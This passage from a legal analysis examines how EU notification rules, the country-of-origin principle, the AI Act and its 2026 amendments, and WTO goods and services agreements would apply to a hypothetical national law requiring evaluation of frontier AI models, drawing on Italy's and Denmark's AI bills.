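Sousa (2026), in *Grand Chamber clarifies age verification obligations, the country-of-origin principle and intermediary liability*, notes that the Court read the coordinated field broadly, so that it can include criminal and road traffic law. A government therefore cannot avoid the country-of-origin principle by putting its AI rules in a general statute. Under the judgment, a member state can still act against a foreign provider, but it needs a general law at home and a separate, reasoned decision for each company.

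### A fine under the invented law

Suppose a member state adopts the invented law and fines a developer based in Dublin for releasing a model without the evaluation in clause (a). The developer's lawyers would check whether the government had notified the draft and observed the standstill. They would also look at the country-of-origin principle, which could defeat the fine even if the government had done both.

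| Clause | The government never notified the draft, or adopted it during the standstill | The government followed TRIS, but the developer is established in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluation before release | The court disapplies it, provided that it targets online services | It cannot bind the developer as a general rule |
| (b) Safety framework and incident reports | The court disapplies it | It cannot bind the developer as a general rule |
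| (c) Inspection of code and weights | The court disapplies it if it targets online services | The regulator probably needs an individual order with specific grounds |
| (d) Suspension | The court disapplies the power, and any suspension based on it fails | A suspension can stand if the regulator met the conditions of Article 3(4) |

The end of the standstill is easy to misjudge. If a detailed opinion moved it from 3 May to 2 June 2027, a parliament that kept to a final vote planned for 20 May would adopt an unenforceable law, because the standstill would still be in force.

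Individual orders fit clause (d) much better than clause (a). A regulator can act against a developer from another member state only if it has grounds to believe that the particular service causes harm or a serious and grave risk of it. A pre-release evaluation is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, so the regulator would often need the results before it could demand the test. It might instead rely on incidents with an earlier version of the model, or on risks that the developer had described in its own safety framework. A suspension usually comes later, when there is more evidence.

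The country-of-origin principle protects only providers established in the EU. A company serving European customers directly from California could not use it, though it could still rely on a missing TRIS notification. Many large companies operate in Europe through Irish subsidiaries, as Google and Meta did when they challenged the Austrian law. Oddly, clause (a) could bind companies with no European establishment and the adopting state's own developers, but not a competitor in Dublin.

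### The complaint about Piracy Shield

Companies also use a missing notification as an argument outside court. Italy's Piracy Shield lets rightsholders report websites that illegally stream football matches and other content. Internet providers must block the reported sites within 30 minutes. In October 2024 the system mistakenly blocked Google Drive across Italy for about three hours.

In January 2025, CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies such as Apple and Google, complained to the Commission that Italy had sent neither the 2023 law behind Piracy Shield nor later changes to its copyright law through TRIS (*Lack of TRIS Notification and Concerns Over Impacts on Legitimate Websites*, 2025). It asked that Italy withdraw both and notify them. It did not argue that courts should refuse to apply them, although courts would have to do so if the laws contained technical regulations.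 The Live Content Coalition, a group of rightsholders, replied two weeks later that platform representatives were trying to undermine action against piracy (*LCC letter to the European Commission 3 Feb 2025*, 2025).

Italy's answer covers only part of the complaint. In a response that the European Commission circulated in June 2025, the Italian communications regulator listed notifications of its own copyright regulation and its amendments from 2013, 2018, 2020 and 2023, but the complaint was about acts of parliament. The regulator also pointed out that copyright is exempt from the country-of-origin principle, so a foreign company could not rely on it here. The regulator had ordered Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary to act against pirate sites. Microsoft complied, while Cloudflare did not reply. If Italy fined a company for ignoring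 such an order, the missing notification would be an obvious defence to try.

By then the regulator had notified further amendments, though the complaint may not have prompted this, since the regulator had notified earlier amendments too. CCIA Europe's *Concerns regarding proposed amendments to the Italian Piracy Shield platform* (2025) urged the Commission to issue a detailed opinion on the new amendments. The Commission wrote to the Italian foreign minister in June 2025. *EU raises concerns over Italy's anti-piracy system* (Pekic, 2025) reports that the Commission praised Italy's efforts against piracy in the letter but raised possible conflicts with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and with freedom of expression.

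### Should a missed notification defeat a safety rule?

In *CIA Security*, the United Kingdom objected that if courts cannot enforce a safety regulation, the country has a gap in its law until the government replaces it. The Court of Justice replied that a government in a hurry could use the urgent procedure. This reply is weak because the urgent procedure does not help a government that did not realise it had to notify.

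A better defence of making unnotified rules unenforceable is that notifying need not delay a law much, since the three months can run while parliament debates. If the ministry makes a mistake, it can notify the rule and adopt it again, as Belgium did. The alternative penalty, an infringement case against the government, is slow. Greece lost one over an unnotified law and did not notify a first draft of the correction until May 2008, well after the Commission's deadline. If infringement cases were the only penalty, companies would have to obey the unlawful rule in the meantime.

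Still, notifying a rule is easier than recognising that it must be notified. Germany did not notify a law that gave press publishers rights against search engines, and in *VG Media* the Court held that it should have if the rule specifically targeted online services. The classification is newer for AI rules, and parliaments add clauses late. A mistake may also come to light only when the first fine reaches a court, perhaps years after adoption. The developer then escapes the fine even if its model was dangerous, and the people the rule was meant to protect suffer for the ministry's mistake.

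On balance, the penalty seems defensible for TRIS, because a government can avoid it by taking care and can repair a mistake in a few months. The country-of-origin principle is harder to defend on that ground, because no notification would let a government apply clause (a) as a general rule to a developer in Dublin.

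## What has the EU procedure done to national AI bills?

So far the EU procedure has changed national AI bills and perhaps slowed them a little, but it has not blocked any known bill. Italy passed its AI law after dropping some of the provisions the Commission had objected to and keeping others. Denmark's bill against deepfakes, which are realistic AI imitations of real people, reached the Danish parliament well behind schedule. Neither bill would have required developers to test their models. No government is known to have notified a rule that would, probably mainly because the AI Act leaves member states almost no room for one.

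### The room the AI Act leaves

The AI Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to replace differing national rules with common ones to support the single market. As a regulation, it applies in every member state without national implementing laws. According to its first recital (one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles), the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to.

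| Subject | What the AI Act settles | What a member state may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | The list of bans | Restrict remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, more tightly |
| High-risk systems | The requirements and the conformity assessment | Protect workers better when employers use AI |
| Transparency | Who must disclose or label AI-generated content | Punish people who misuse such content |
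| General-purpose models | The duties of providers, and who enforces them | Ask the Commission to act |
| Penalties | The maximum fines | Write the detailed rules within those limits |
| Military, defence and national security uses | Nothing, as they are outside the Act | Legislate, within the rest of EU law |

Much of the work left to national parliaments is administrative. A typical example is the implementing bill that Germany's government sent to the upper house in February 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital legislation, the bill would make the Federal Network Agency the main supervisor and create an independent chamber within it for high-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes. Provisions like these are exempt from TRIS.

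Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by fining providers. It has had this power since 2 August 2026 and exercises it through its AI Office. A national authority may ask the Commission to act. It may also ask the AI Office for information about a model if it needs this to investigate a high-risk system and cannot get it otherwise.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

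The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025, and negotiators reached agreement on 6 May 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July. That was six days before most obligations for high-risk systems were due to begin.

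Those obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and in 2028 for others. The agreed text, published as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly gained time.

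The Commission is unlikely to agree that the delay restores member states' freedom to legislate until December 2027. In November 2024, it assessed Italy's AI bill against the Act and objected, although the Act had entered into force only three months earlier and none of its obligations applied yet. By that reasoning, member states can no longer legislate on a subject once the EU has done so, regardless of when companies must comply.

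Other amendments leave member states less room to legislate. The AI Office already supervised AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including most well-known chatbots. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the new text clarifies the office's exclusive competence, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that its enforcement powers have grown. Under a new recital, the Commission and national authorities should also make sure that their supervision of sectoral and national laws does not overlap or diverge. Recitals are not binding on their own, but the Commission could easily cite this one in its next objection to a national bill.

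The amendments also ban AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material because their provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Companies that release image generators therefore have to build in safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse. Member states can no longer set their own standards for those safeguards, but they can still punish people who make or share the images.

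### Could a member state adopt clause (a)?

The answer is almost certainly no. Clause (a) of the invented law applies to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and reduce the risks they find. Practically every model within clause (a) is therefore already subject to an EU evaluation duty, which the Commission alone enforces.

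The government could reply that clause (a) merely adds to the duty. The Act lets providers run the evaluations themselves. The Commission's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, calls for independent external evaluators but allows exceptions. Clause (a) would therefore make external evaluation compulsory where the EU has chosen to leave it flexible. This is the strongest reason to think the clause unlawful, because a provider could meet every EU requirement and still be unable to release its model in one member state.

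A cleverer defence relies on the wording of the first recital, which mentions restrictions on AI *systems*. The Act treats a model as a component of a system and regulates models in a separate chapter, so a lawyer could argue that the recital doesn't restrict national rules on models. This argument probably fails, because the chapter on models covers the same companies, models and risks as clause (a), and it would be odd for the EU to reserve enforcement to the Commission but let 27 parliaments write competing duties.

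Under Article 114(5) of the EU treaty, a member state may introduce a stricter rule after harmonisation if it has new scientific evidence on the protection of the environment or the working environment and the problem is specific to that state. The Commission then has six months to approve or reject the rule. Clause (a) would fail the second condition, if not the first, because a dangerous model is dangerous in every member state.

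A government could still arrange testing without placing a general duty on developers. It could pay its own experts to test models already on the market, or demand evaluations of the models its ministries buy, within the limits of procurement law. It could also restrict a model for genuine reasons of national security. None of these measures would stop a developer from releasing an untested model to the public. Clauses (b), (c) and (d) would face much the same objection as clause (a), because the Act also regulates safety documentation, incident reports, inspections and market restrictions for the most powerful models.

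### Italy's law before and after the Commission's objection

Italy's bill was much broader than the invented law and less technical. It set out principles for AI in health care, work, the professions, the courts and public administration, named the supervisory authorities and created new criminal offences. The cabinet approved it on 23 April 2024, and the government notified it through TRIS. On 5 November 2024 the Commission responded with detailed opinion C(2024) 7814.

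According to Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation*, the Commission criticised virtually all the key points of Italy's AI bill. The firm said the easiest solution would be for Italy to withdraw the bill. Italy amended it instead.

| Point | The notified bill | What the Commission wanted | The law adopted in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Its own definitions of AI systems and models | A direct reference to the AI Act's definitions | Refers to the AI Act |
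| Professions | Professionals such as lawyers may use AI only for supporting tasks | No restrictions on systems that are not high-risk | Keeps the restriction |
| Health care | Patients must hear that AI is in use, what its benefits are and how it reaches decisions | A duty to tell patients only that AI is in use | Requires only that |
| Labelling | A prominent mark on AI-generated content | No overlap with the AI Act's own labelling duties | Contains no such mark |
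| Authorities | Two government agencies | Independent authorities | Keeps the two agencies |
| Penalties | The government to set them later by decree | Consistency with the AI Act's penalty article | Leaves them to decrees |

The change to the definitions in Italy's bill is the best documented. JD Supra's *AI Watch* attributes it directly to the Commission's intervention. If Italy had defined an AI model differently from the EU, one law could have covered a developer's product while the other did not, and every later dispute would have begun with an argument about which definition applied.

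ADVANT Nctm's *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025), an Italian law firm's analysis dated the day after the Senate approved the bill in March 2025, counts only the definitions as resolved. The final law resolves somewhat more, since Article 7 contains the shorter duty to inform patients and the labelling provision has been removed. Confindustria's *DdL Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a comment by Italy's employers' federation, also describes the Senate's version as closer to the AI Act than the original.

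Italy hardly changed its rules on the professions. Article 13 of the law still confines AI to supporting tasks and requires the human's intellectual work to predominate. The Commission objected that this applies to every AI system, including ones that the AI Act treats as harmless. A translator who uses AI for the first draft of a contract breaks no EU rule, but may have trouble showing that human work predominated. Italy can answer that it is regulating translators and lawyers, whose professional rules are largely a national matter, and that any effect on the sale of AI is secondary. That seems a reasonable defence of a lawyer's duty to tell clients about the use of AI, but a weaker defence of a general limit on what the tool may do.

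The dispute over authorities is more serious, because the AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently. Italy put the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) in charge of designating certification bodies and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) in charge of supervision and inspections. Both answer to the government. According to Cloud Summit's *Italy pioneers Europe's first national AI law amid regulatory tensions*, the Commission objected that they were governmental bodies, but the adopted law kept them. The objection is easy to understand when the police or a ministry uses a high-risk system, since one arm of the government would then inspect another.

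The Commission's point on penalties is harder to assess. The AI Act sets maximum fines and requires member states to write the detailed rules, so a national decree is necessary. Italy's government gave preliminary approval to two draft decrees in June 2026. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2026), the first covers the authorities' powers, supervision and sanctions, and the second covers AI in policing as well as civil and criminal liability. A decree of 9 September 2026 has since dealt with criminal law and corporate liability. Whether Italy followed the Commission on administrative fines depends on the decree that sets them, not on the law of 2025.

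Parliament also added a clause to the final law requiring the government to regulate the use of data, algorithms and mathematical methods in training AI. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe*, the government must set out the legal regime for training activities under Article 16. Because this clause only empowers the government, Italy probably did not need to notify it. But Italy would have to notify a decree that regulated how developers train their models, and the Commission would have good grounds to object that the AI Act already covers much of the field.

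A similar addition nearly went into the law itself. In November 2024, weeks after the detailed opinion, a proposed amendment would have required generative AI services to identify and track the sources their systems learn from. The AI Act requires considerably less of providers of general-purpose models, namely a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content. If the Senate had accepted the amendment, Italy would have had to notify the bill again and would very likely have received a second detailed opinion.

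The standstill itself did not delay Italy's bill. The Commission can deliver a detailed opinion only within three months of receiving a draft, so it must have received the bill between early August and early November 2024. The four-month wait therefore ended by early March 2025 at the latest, before the Senate first voted on 20 March. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Provisions and Delegation to Government on Artificial Intelligence*, the Senate gave final approval on 17 September, nearly 17 months after the cabinet had adopted the bill. ADVANT Nctm attributes part of the Senate's slowness to the need to deal with the Commission's objections, which is a real delay but not one the directive imposed.

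Italy's AI law has been in force since 10 October 2025, so companies there must comply with several of its provisions before the corresponding parts of the AI Act apply. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes doubts about whether those provisions are consistent with EU law. A company can argue before an Italian court that such a provision conflicts with the AI Act, whether or not Italy notified the law.

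### Denmark's deepfake bill and its three starting dates

In June 2025 Denmark's governing parties and six others agreed to use copyright law, an unusual choice, to give everyone a right against realistic digital imitations of themselves. The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025) would prohibit making a realistic digitally generated imitation of a person's appearance, voice or other physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent (section 73a). It would also give performers and artists a similar right over imitations of their performances (section 65a). Both rights would last until 50 years after the person's death. Section 73a would mostly exempt satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers the rights or essential interests of others.

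The bill relies on platforms to remove the imitations but does not order them to. A video that breaches section 73a becomes illegal content under Danish law, and the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content. The Danish authorities explained in the European Commission's *Notification of a draft text from a Member State* (2025) that online services would have no additional commitments, but users could report more content to them. This approach lets a small country get large platforms to act without passing its own platform law, which the country-of-origin principle would probably block.

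Denmark notified the draft on 31 October 2025, after withdrawing a first notification (2025/642/DK). The Commission sent comments on 3 February 2026, the deadline according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It sent them under Article 5(2) of the directive, which covers comments, so they did not extend the standstill or require Denmark to reply, although Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* calls them an opinion.

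The Commission issued only comments, but they were severe. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, quotes several of them in *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes*. The Commission invited Denmark to protect personal characteristics by some means other than copyright, which exists to reward creative work and is poorly suited to protecting a face or a voice. It found the term "imitation" of a performance unclear. It also warned that section 65a would in effect make content-sharing platforms filter uploads for imitated performances, a wider duty than EU copyright law imposes.

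EU law protects performers for 50 years after a performance. If a singer performed in 2026 and died in 2076, the EU right would expire that year, but the Danish right against imitations would last until 2126. The Commission asked Denmark to review how long its right would last.

The Danish bill conflicts with the AI Act, although neither law looks faulty by itself. From August 2026 the Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that AI made them. The Danish protection for performers depends on whether the audience is likely to confuse the imitation with a real recording. If someone clones a singer's voice, releases a song and labels it as AI-generated, the label satisfies the AI Act but also removes the confusion, so the singer might lose the protection that Denmark meant to create. The Commission asked Denmark to make clear that a label does not affect the assessment of confusion.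 That amendment would make the Danish law more protective, even though the procedure is designed to remove trade barriers.

Accounts of the bill give different starting dates because the date moved. The ministry's July 2025 consultation draft would have taken effect on 31 March 2026, a date COMMUNIA repeated the following spring. The notified draft gives 1 July 2026, as does IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), a note from an EU agency. Both dates passed without a law. The government introduced its bill on 8 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes that it can take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). That would be about 1 January 2027, if parliament passes the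 bill.

The notification probably explains the first of these shifts. The standstill lasted until early February, which would have left parliament less than two months to pass the bill by 31 March. The notification explains much less of the second. Denmark was free to adopt the bill from 4 February 2026, but the government waited another eight months before introducing it. Redrafting in response to the Commission may account for some of that time.

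The October 2026 bill still exempts satire and criticism, except when they are dangerous misinformation. The Commission's influence will show in whether the final act still uses copyright law, still protects performers for 50 years after death and mentions AI labels. B.T. describes the bill as a way to make technology companies remove unlawful deepfakes quickly. If parliament added a removal deadline for platforms, the act would go beyond what Denmark notified, and the government would have to notify again.

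### The other AI notifications

The list of known AI notifications from 2025 and 2026 is short, though the database may contain others with less obvious titles. Italy's 2024 bill is included for comparison.

| Notification | Subject | What the Commission or the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2024 | General AI law | Detailed opinion on 5 November 2024; Italy adopted an amended law in September 2025 |
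| Denmark, 2025/642/DK | Deepfakes | Denmark withdrew it and notified again |
| Denmark, 2025/0654/DK | Deepfakes | Comments on 3 February 2026; bill before parliament since October 2026 |
| Italy, 2026/0166/IT | Guidelines on AI in public administration | Notified on 31 March 2026 |

The last entry is a set of guidelines from AgID on how public bodies should adopt AI, according to the European Commission's *Notification of a draft text from a Member State* (2026). The guidelines cover governance, data quality, security and legal compliance, and include tools for assessing risks and impacts. They apply to all AI systems that public administrations use, subject to the AI Act.

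Italy's decision to notify its guidelines for civil servants shows how far the duty to notify reaches. Italy classed the guidelines as a rule on online services. A supplier whose product does not fit them will struggle to sell it to an Italian ministry, even though they do not look like a trade barrier. A government that wants powerful models evaluated could likewise make evaluation a condition of AI use in its own offices, but this would leave private users unprotected.

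### How much influence the cases reveal

In Italy, the Commission mostly got the changes that were easy for the government to make. Replacing a definition took little effort, and dropping a national label that duplicated a European one was nearly as easy. Italy did not create a new independent authority, which would have required money, staff and a government willing to give up control. But it did drop the duty to explain an algorithm's reasoning to patients, which had some substance, so detailed opinions can work on more than trivial points.

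The Commission's leverage comes from what it can do after a bill becomes law. A government that expects no lawsuit can keep the provisions it cares about. In Italy's case, the Commission would have to decide whether the independence of two agencies is worth taking the country to the Court of Justice. It would have far more reason to sue over clause (a), which would affect the one part of the AI Act that the Commission enforces alone. The companies affected could also afford to challenge the law themselves.

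None of the notifications concerned a duty to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). The Italian and Danish bills dealt mainly with people who use AI and people harmed by it. Any prediction about clause (a) therefore rests on the AI Act's text and the Commission's general attitude. Two countries are also too few to say how a typical government responds. Italy wanted to be first with a national AI law, and a less eager government might have withdrawn its bill.

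### Uniform rules or national experiments

Avoiding delay is a better argument for uniform rules than saving money, which is the usual one. Twenty-seven regulators could each hold up a release, and a developer that wanted to launch everywhere at once would have to wait for the slowest. If an evaluation costs €2 million and every member state demanded its own, a developer would pay €54 million to release one model across the EU. That would deter a start-up, but clause (a) applies only above 10^26 operations, and a company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford the tests.

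Security is another reason to avoid separate national tests. A thorough evaluation may give the testers access to the model's weights, and each additional testing body is another place from which someone could steal them. There is also little reason to think that national tests would find different things, because a model that can help design a weapon can do so in any member state. Hogan Lovells also makes an argument about competitiveness, citing the report in which Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, blames overlapping laws for holding back European technology companies.

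Supporters of national experiments can argue that EU rules take effect slowly. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but many of its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until the end of 2027 or later, and AI will have changed a great deal by then. A country that acts earlier can find out what works, as some American states are doing with their frontier laws. On deepfakes, according to the IP Helpdesk, France and Italy have used criminal law while Denmark has turned to copyright, so within a few years it should be possible to compare how quickly each approach gets a harmful video removed.

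However, the EU has legislated faster than this suggests. The 2026 amendments went from proposal to law in about eight months, and legislators added the ban on AI systems that produce intimate images during that time. Italy's national law took twice as long. But the Commission also moves quickly when it wants to relax rules, which is a drawback for people who want stricter ones.

Uniform rules seem better for testing frontier models, provided that the AI Office uses its powers. If it does not, member states cannot step in. For AI systems under national supervision, the Act lets a national authority provisionally restrict a system it finds dangerous, and the restriction stands unless another member state or the Commission objects in time. The Act has no similar provision for general-purpose models. Adding one would let a member state act on evidence about a particular model while the Commission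 decides, without letting every parliament pass its own testing law.

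## Does an AI safety rule fall under WTO rules on products or on services?

A rule on an AI model built into a machine falls under the WTO's product rules, while a rule on a model that people use over the internet more likely falls under its services rules. A law that covers both kinds of model usually falls under both sets of rules. Under the TBT Agreement, which covers products, a WTO member outside the EU that wanted to adopt the invented law would have to send the draft to other governments, consider their comments and restrict trade no more than necessary. Under GATS, the WTO's agreement on services, it may have to do little more than publish the law.

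No WTO panel is known to have ruled on an AI law, so lawyers argue from cases about asbestos, sardines, seals and biofuel.

### The three-part test

The TBT Agreement defines a technical regulation as a document that lays down product characteristics "or their related processes and production methods", and with which compliance is mandatory. The WTO Appellate Body, the organisation's appeal tribunal, turned this definition into a test in *EC – Asbestos* (2001). France had banned asbestos and products containing it, with temporary exceptions, and Canada had complained. The test has three parts:

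- The rule must apply to an identifiable product or group of products.
- It must lay down one or more characteristics of that product.
- Compliance must be mandatory.

A rule can meet this test without naming the product. In *EC – Sardines* (2002), the Appellate Body held that an EU regulation that let only one European species be sold as preserved sardines also applied to a Pacific species it never mentioned. A law on "models trained with at least 10^26 operations" would therefore be specific enough, even though it names no model.

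A characteristic can be any objectively definable feature, quality or distinguishing mark. The Appellate Body's examples include composition, size, flammability, labelling and packaging. A rule can also require that a product lack a feature, as France's ban on products containing asbestos did. By the same logic, a rule that a model must not explain how to make nerve gas would lay down a characteristic. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but a regulator can measure how often it refuses a fixed set of 1,000 dangerous requests, much as a laboratory measures how easily a fabric burns.

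A plain ban may not count as a technical regulation. *What is a “Technical Regulation” in the TBT Agreement?* explains that the French measure might not have qualified if it had banned only asbestos fibres. It qualified because it also required other products to contain no asbestos. A law that only barred one named model from sale would probably fail the test, while a law against any model with a certain dangerous capability would have a better chance of passing.

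### Seals, biofuel and production methods

The Appellate Body narrowed the definition in *EC – Seal Products* (2014). The EU had banned products containing seal from its market, with exceptions for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, hunts to manage marine resources, and travellers' own purchases. The panel had treated this like the asbestos ban, since products had to be free of seal. The Appellate Body disagreed. It looked at the measure as a whole and decided that its main feature was a set of conditions about who had hunted the seal and why, so the measure did not lay down product characteristics.

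*What is a "Technical Regulation" in the TBT Agreement?* calls this reasoning rather arbitrary. The EU more plausibly began with a ban and added the exceptions afterwards, and the same measure could be described either way. The criticism matters for AI because most AI laws mix requirements for the model with duties on the company. A panel would apply the TBT Agreement if it saw the model requirements as the main feature, but might not if it gave that place to the company duties.

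The Appellate Body required a sufficient connection between a production method and a product's characteristics for the two to be "related", but it did not say how close the connection must be. Teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) note that the way a product is made can affect its characteristics, and that regulating the method may then make more sense. Heating milk to kill bacteria clearly changes the milk, while the wages of dairy workers do not. Trade lawyers call methods that leave the product's characteristics unchanged "non-product-related", and WTO members have long disagreed about whether the TBT Agreement covers rules on them.

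The panel in *EU – Palm Oil (Malaysia)* (2024) took a wider view of product characteristics. The EU had limited how far biofuel made from palm oil could count towards its renewable energy targets, because growing the crop can lead to the clearing of forests. Although fuel from cleared land burns like any other, the panel found that the measure regulated the characteristics biofuels needed to qualify as renewable energy. On this reading, a product's eligibility for an official category can be a characteristic, even if nobody could detect it by examining the product. Later panels need not follow the decision, and the Appellate Body, which could have reconciled it with the seals case, has been unable to hear appeals since the end of 2019.

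### The test applied to hard cases

A robot with an AI model inside it is the simplest case. *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) treats automated vehicles and receptionist robots as ordinary goods, because buying one is much more like buying a machine than hiring a service. A rule that a care robot must stop when someone shouts would therefore be a technical regulation in the WTO sense, even though software makes it stop.

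Downloadable weights are harder to classify as goods or services. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive that a developer could post to a customer. The drive is a good, but the customer could also download the same file. Sekine compares such cases to music, which people can buy on a CD or online, and finds no clear answer to which rules apply. The EU and some countries would apply GATS even where a physical version exists. The argument for applying goods rules seems stronger for weights than for music streaming, because the customer ends up with a lasting copy to run and modify. It would also be odd for the same safety test to fall under different rules depending on whether the weights were posted or downloaded.

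Customers of an online chatbot receive its answers but not the model itself. The TBT Agreement excludes services, so a rule aimed only at online chatbots probably fails the first part of its test for a "technical regulation", because the rule doesn't apply to a product. The same rule would meet the EU definition of the term, because the directive behind TRIS expressly covers rules on online services.

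Rules on how developers train models raise the question left open in the seals case. A law might require developers to remove texts on engineering viruses from the training data. If this makes the model less able to help with such work, the training method affects the product, and the connection looks close enough. A duty to guard the training computers against theft does not change the finished model. A limit on the electricity used in training might change it, since the developer could be forced to build a smaller model, but that would be a side effect.

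A training rule can fall under the agreement if it governs labels. The definition of a technical regulation also covers labelling requirements that apply to "a product, process or production method", and it does not say that the method must relate to a product characteristic. In *US – Tuna II* (2012), the Appellate Body treated US conditions for "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna as a technical regulation, although those conditions concern how and where boats catch the fish. So a rule on when a company may label a model "trained on licensed data" could be a technical regulation, even if a duty to use licensed data were not.

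A duty to publish a safety framework applies to the company. It resembles the conditions about hunters in the seals case, because two identical models could have different legal status depending on what their makers had published. The TBT Agreement could still apply if the duty were part of a larger law, because its definition of a technical regulation includes the "applicable administrative provisions" that accompany requirements for a product. A rule requiring a safety framework as part of the proof that a robot is safe would be such a provision, but a rule requiring one from every large developer, whatever it sells, probably would not.

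Rules on what a government buys are mostly outside both agreements. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* leaves public bodies' purchasing specifications to a separate agreement on government procurement, and GATS exempts procurement from its main obligations. A ministry that bought only evaluated AI models would therefore have at most procurement duties, and only if its country had joined the procurement agreement.

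### Is a mandatory evaluation a conformity assessment procedure?

An AI safety evaluation is a conformity assessment procedure if it checks whether a product meets the relevant requirements of a technical regulation or a standard, which is a voluntary specification from a recognised body. Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) reports in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* that the *Palm Oil* panel read "procedure" broadly enough to include verification, certification and auditing. The panel read "relevant requirements" as the conditions that a regulation or standard obliges a product to meet.

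Clause (a) of the invented law requires a model to pass an evaluation but does not define passing. An accompanying decree might forbid the release of any model that raises a novice's success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by more than a stated amount. That limit would be a characteristic, and the evaluation would be a conformity assessment procedure. If the law instead required testers to look for dangerous abilities and report what they found, the model would have nothing to conform to, and the evaluation would be closer to a government research project. Many evaluations of frontier models are exploratory in this way, partly because there is little agreement on which score should disqualify a model.

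If the approved tester alone decides whether a model is safe enough, a WTO panel would probably still find that the law imposes a requirement, since the model cannot be released without approval. But the requirement would be vague, and other governments would find it hard to say what their companies had to do.

Calling a check a conformity assessment does not settle whether it falls under WTO rules on products or on services. Vietnam's AI law uses the term for something closer to an audit of the provider. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, likewise shows that a company has suitable procedures, and two companies with the same certificate could release very different models.

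### Soprana's argument and Azevedo's doubts

Marta Soprana, a trade law scholar, argues in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) that the EU AI Act is a technical regulation under WTO law because it applies to an identifiable group of products (those that use AI), sets their characteristics according to risk, and is mandatory. Her article concentrates on the AI systems that the Act prohibits and finds potential conflicts with both the TBT Agreement and GATS.

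The step about characteristics is the easiest to attack, because the Act sorts systems largely by use. The same text-analysis software might be high-risk when an employer uses it to rank job applicants and almost unregulated when a shop uses it to sort customer reviews. Asbestos, by contrast, causes cancer in any building. A good reply in support of Soprana is that product law often defines things by their purpose. Toys, for example, are defined as products meant for children to play with, and toy safety rules are accepted as technical regulations.

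Da Fonseca Azevedo, a trade lawyer who has studied AI at the WTO, is less certain. She points out that members have never settled whether AI is a good, a service or an intellectual property right. She also notes that AI laws deal mainly with matters such as opacity, privacy and human rights, which may not be technical characteristics of the system. The laws might instead regulate production methods that are not sufficiently connected to the product. The *Palm Oil* decision helps answer this doubt. If "renewable" can be a characteristic of biofuel, "safe" might be a characteristic of an AI system that meets the Act's conditions.

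The comparison is limited because everyone agreed that biofuel was a good. Soprana's argument is convincing for AI in machines, toys and medical devices, and *Palm Oil* strengthens it. For a chatbot, a panel would first have to find that there was a product, and a broader definition of product characteristics does not help it decide that.

### The services route

Online AI fits more easily under GATS. The WTO Secretariat's report *Trading with Intelligence* (2024) describes developing and implementing AI as "at its core, a computer service". The report does not bind WTO members, but its description fits a sectoral classification that already includes software design and data processing. GATS covers measures affecting trade in services, whatever technology is used, except for services supplied in the exercise of governmental authority and most air transport.

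A rule can fall under GATS without specifying product characteristics, so the dispute over production methods largely does not arise. Sekine cites a definition used in WTO negotiations, under which technical standards for a service include rules on "the manner in which it is supplied". The AI Act's human oversight requirement for high-risk systems easily fits this definition. A duty on a company to publish a safety framework also affects the supply of a service, at least if the company sells access to its models.

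Many obligations under GATS, however, depend on what each country has promised. Every member has a schedule that lists the service sectors it has opened and the limits it has kept. Two central duties, on market access and on treating foreign suppliers no worse than local ones, apply only to listed sectors. According to the WTO, 84 of the 141 schedules contain commitments on computer services, and only 53 cover the whole sector. The 57 schedules without such commitments leave governments free to restrict foreign computer services, although governments must still treat suppliers from different WTO members alike.

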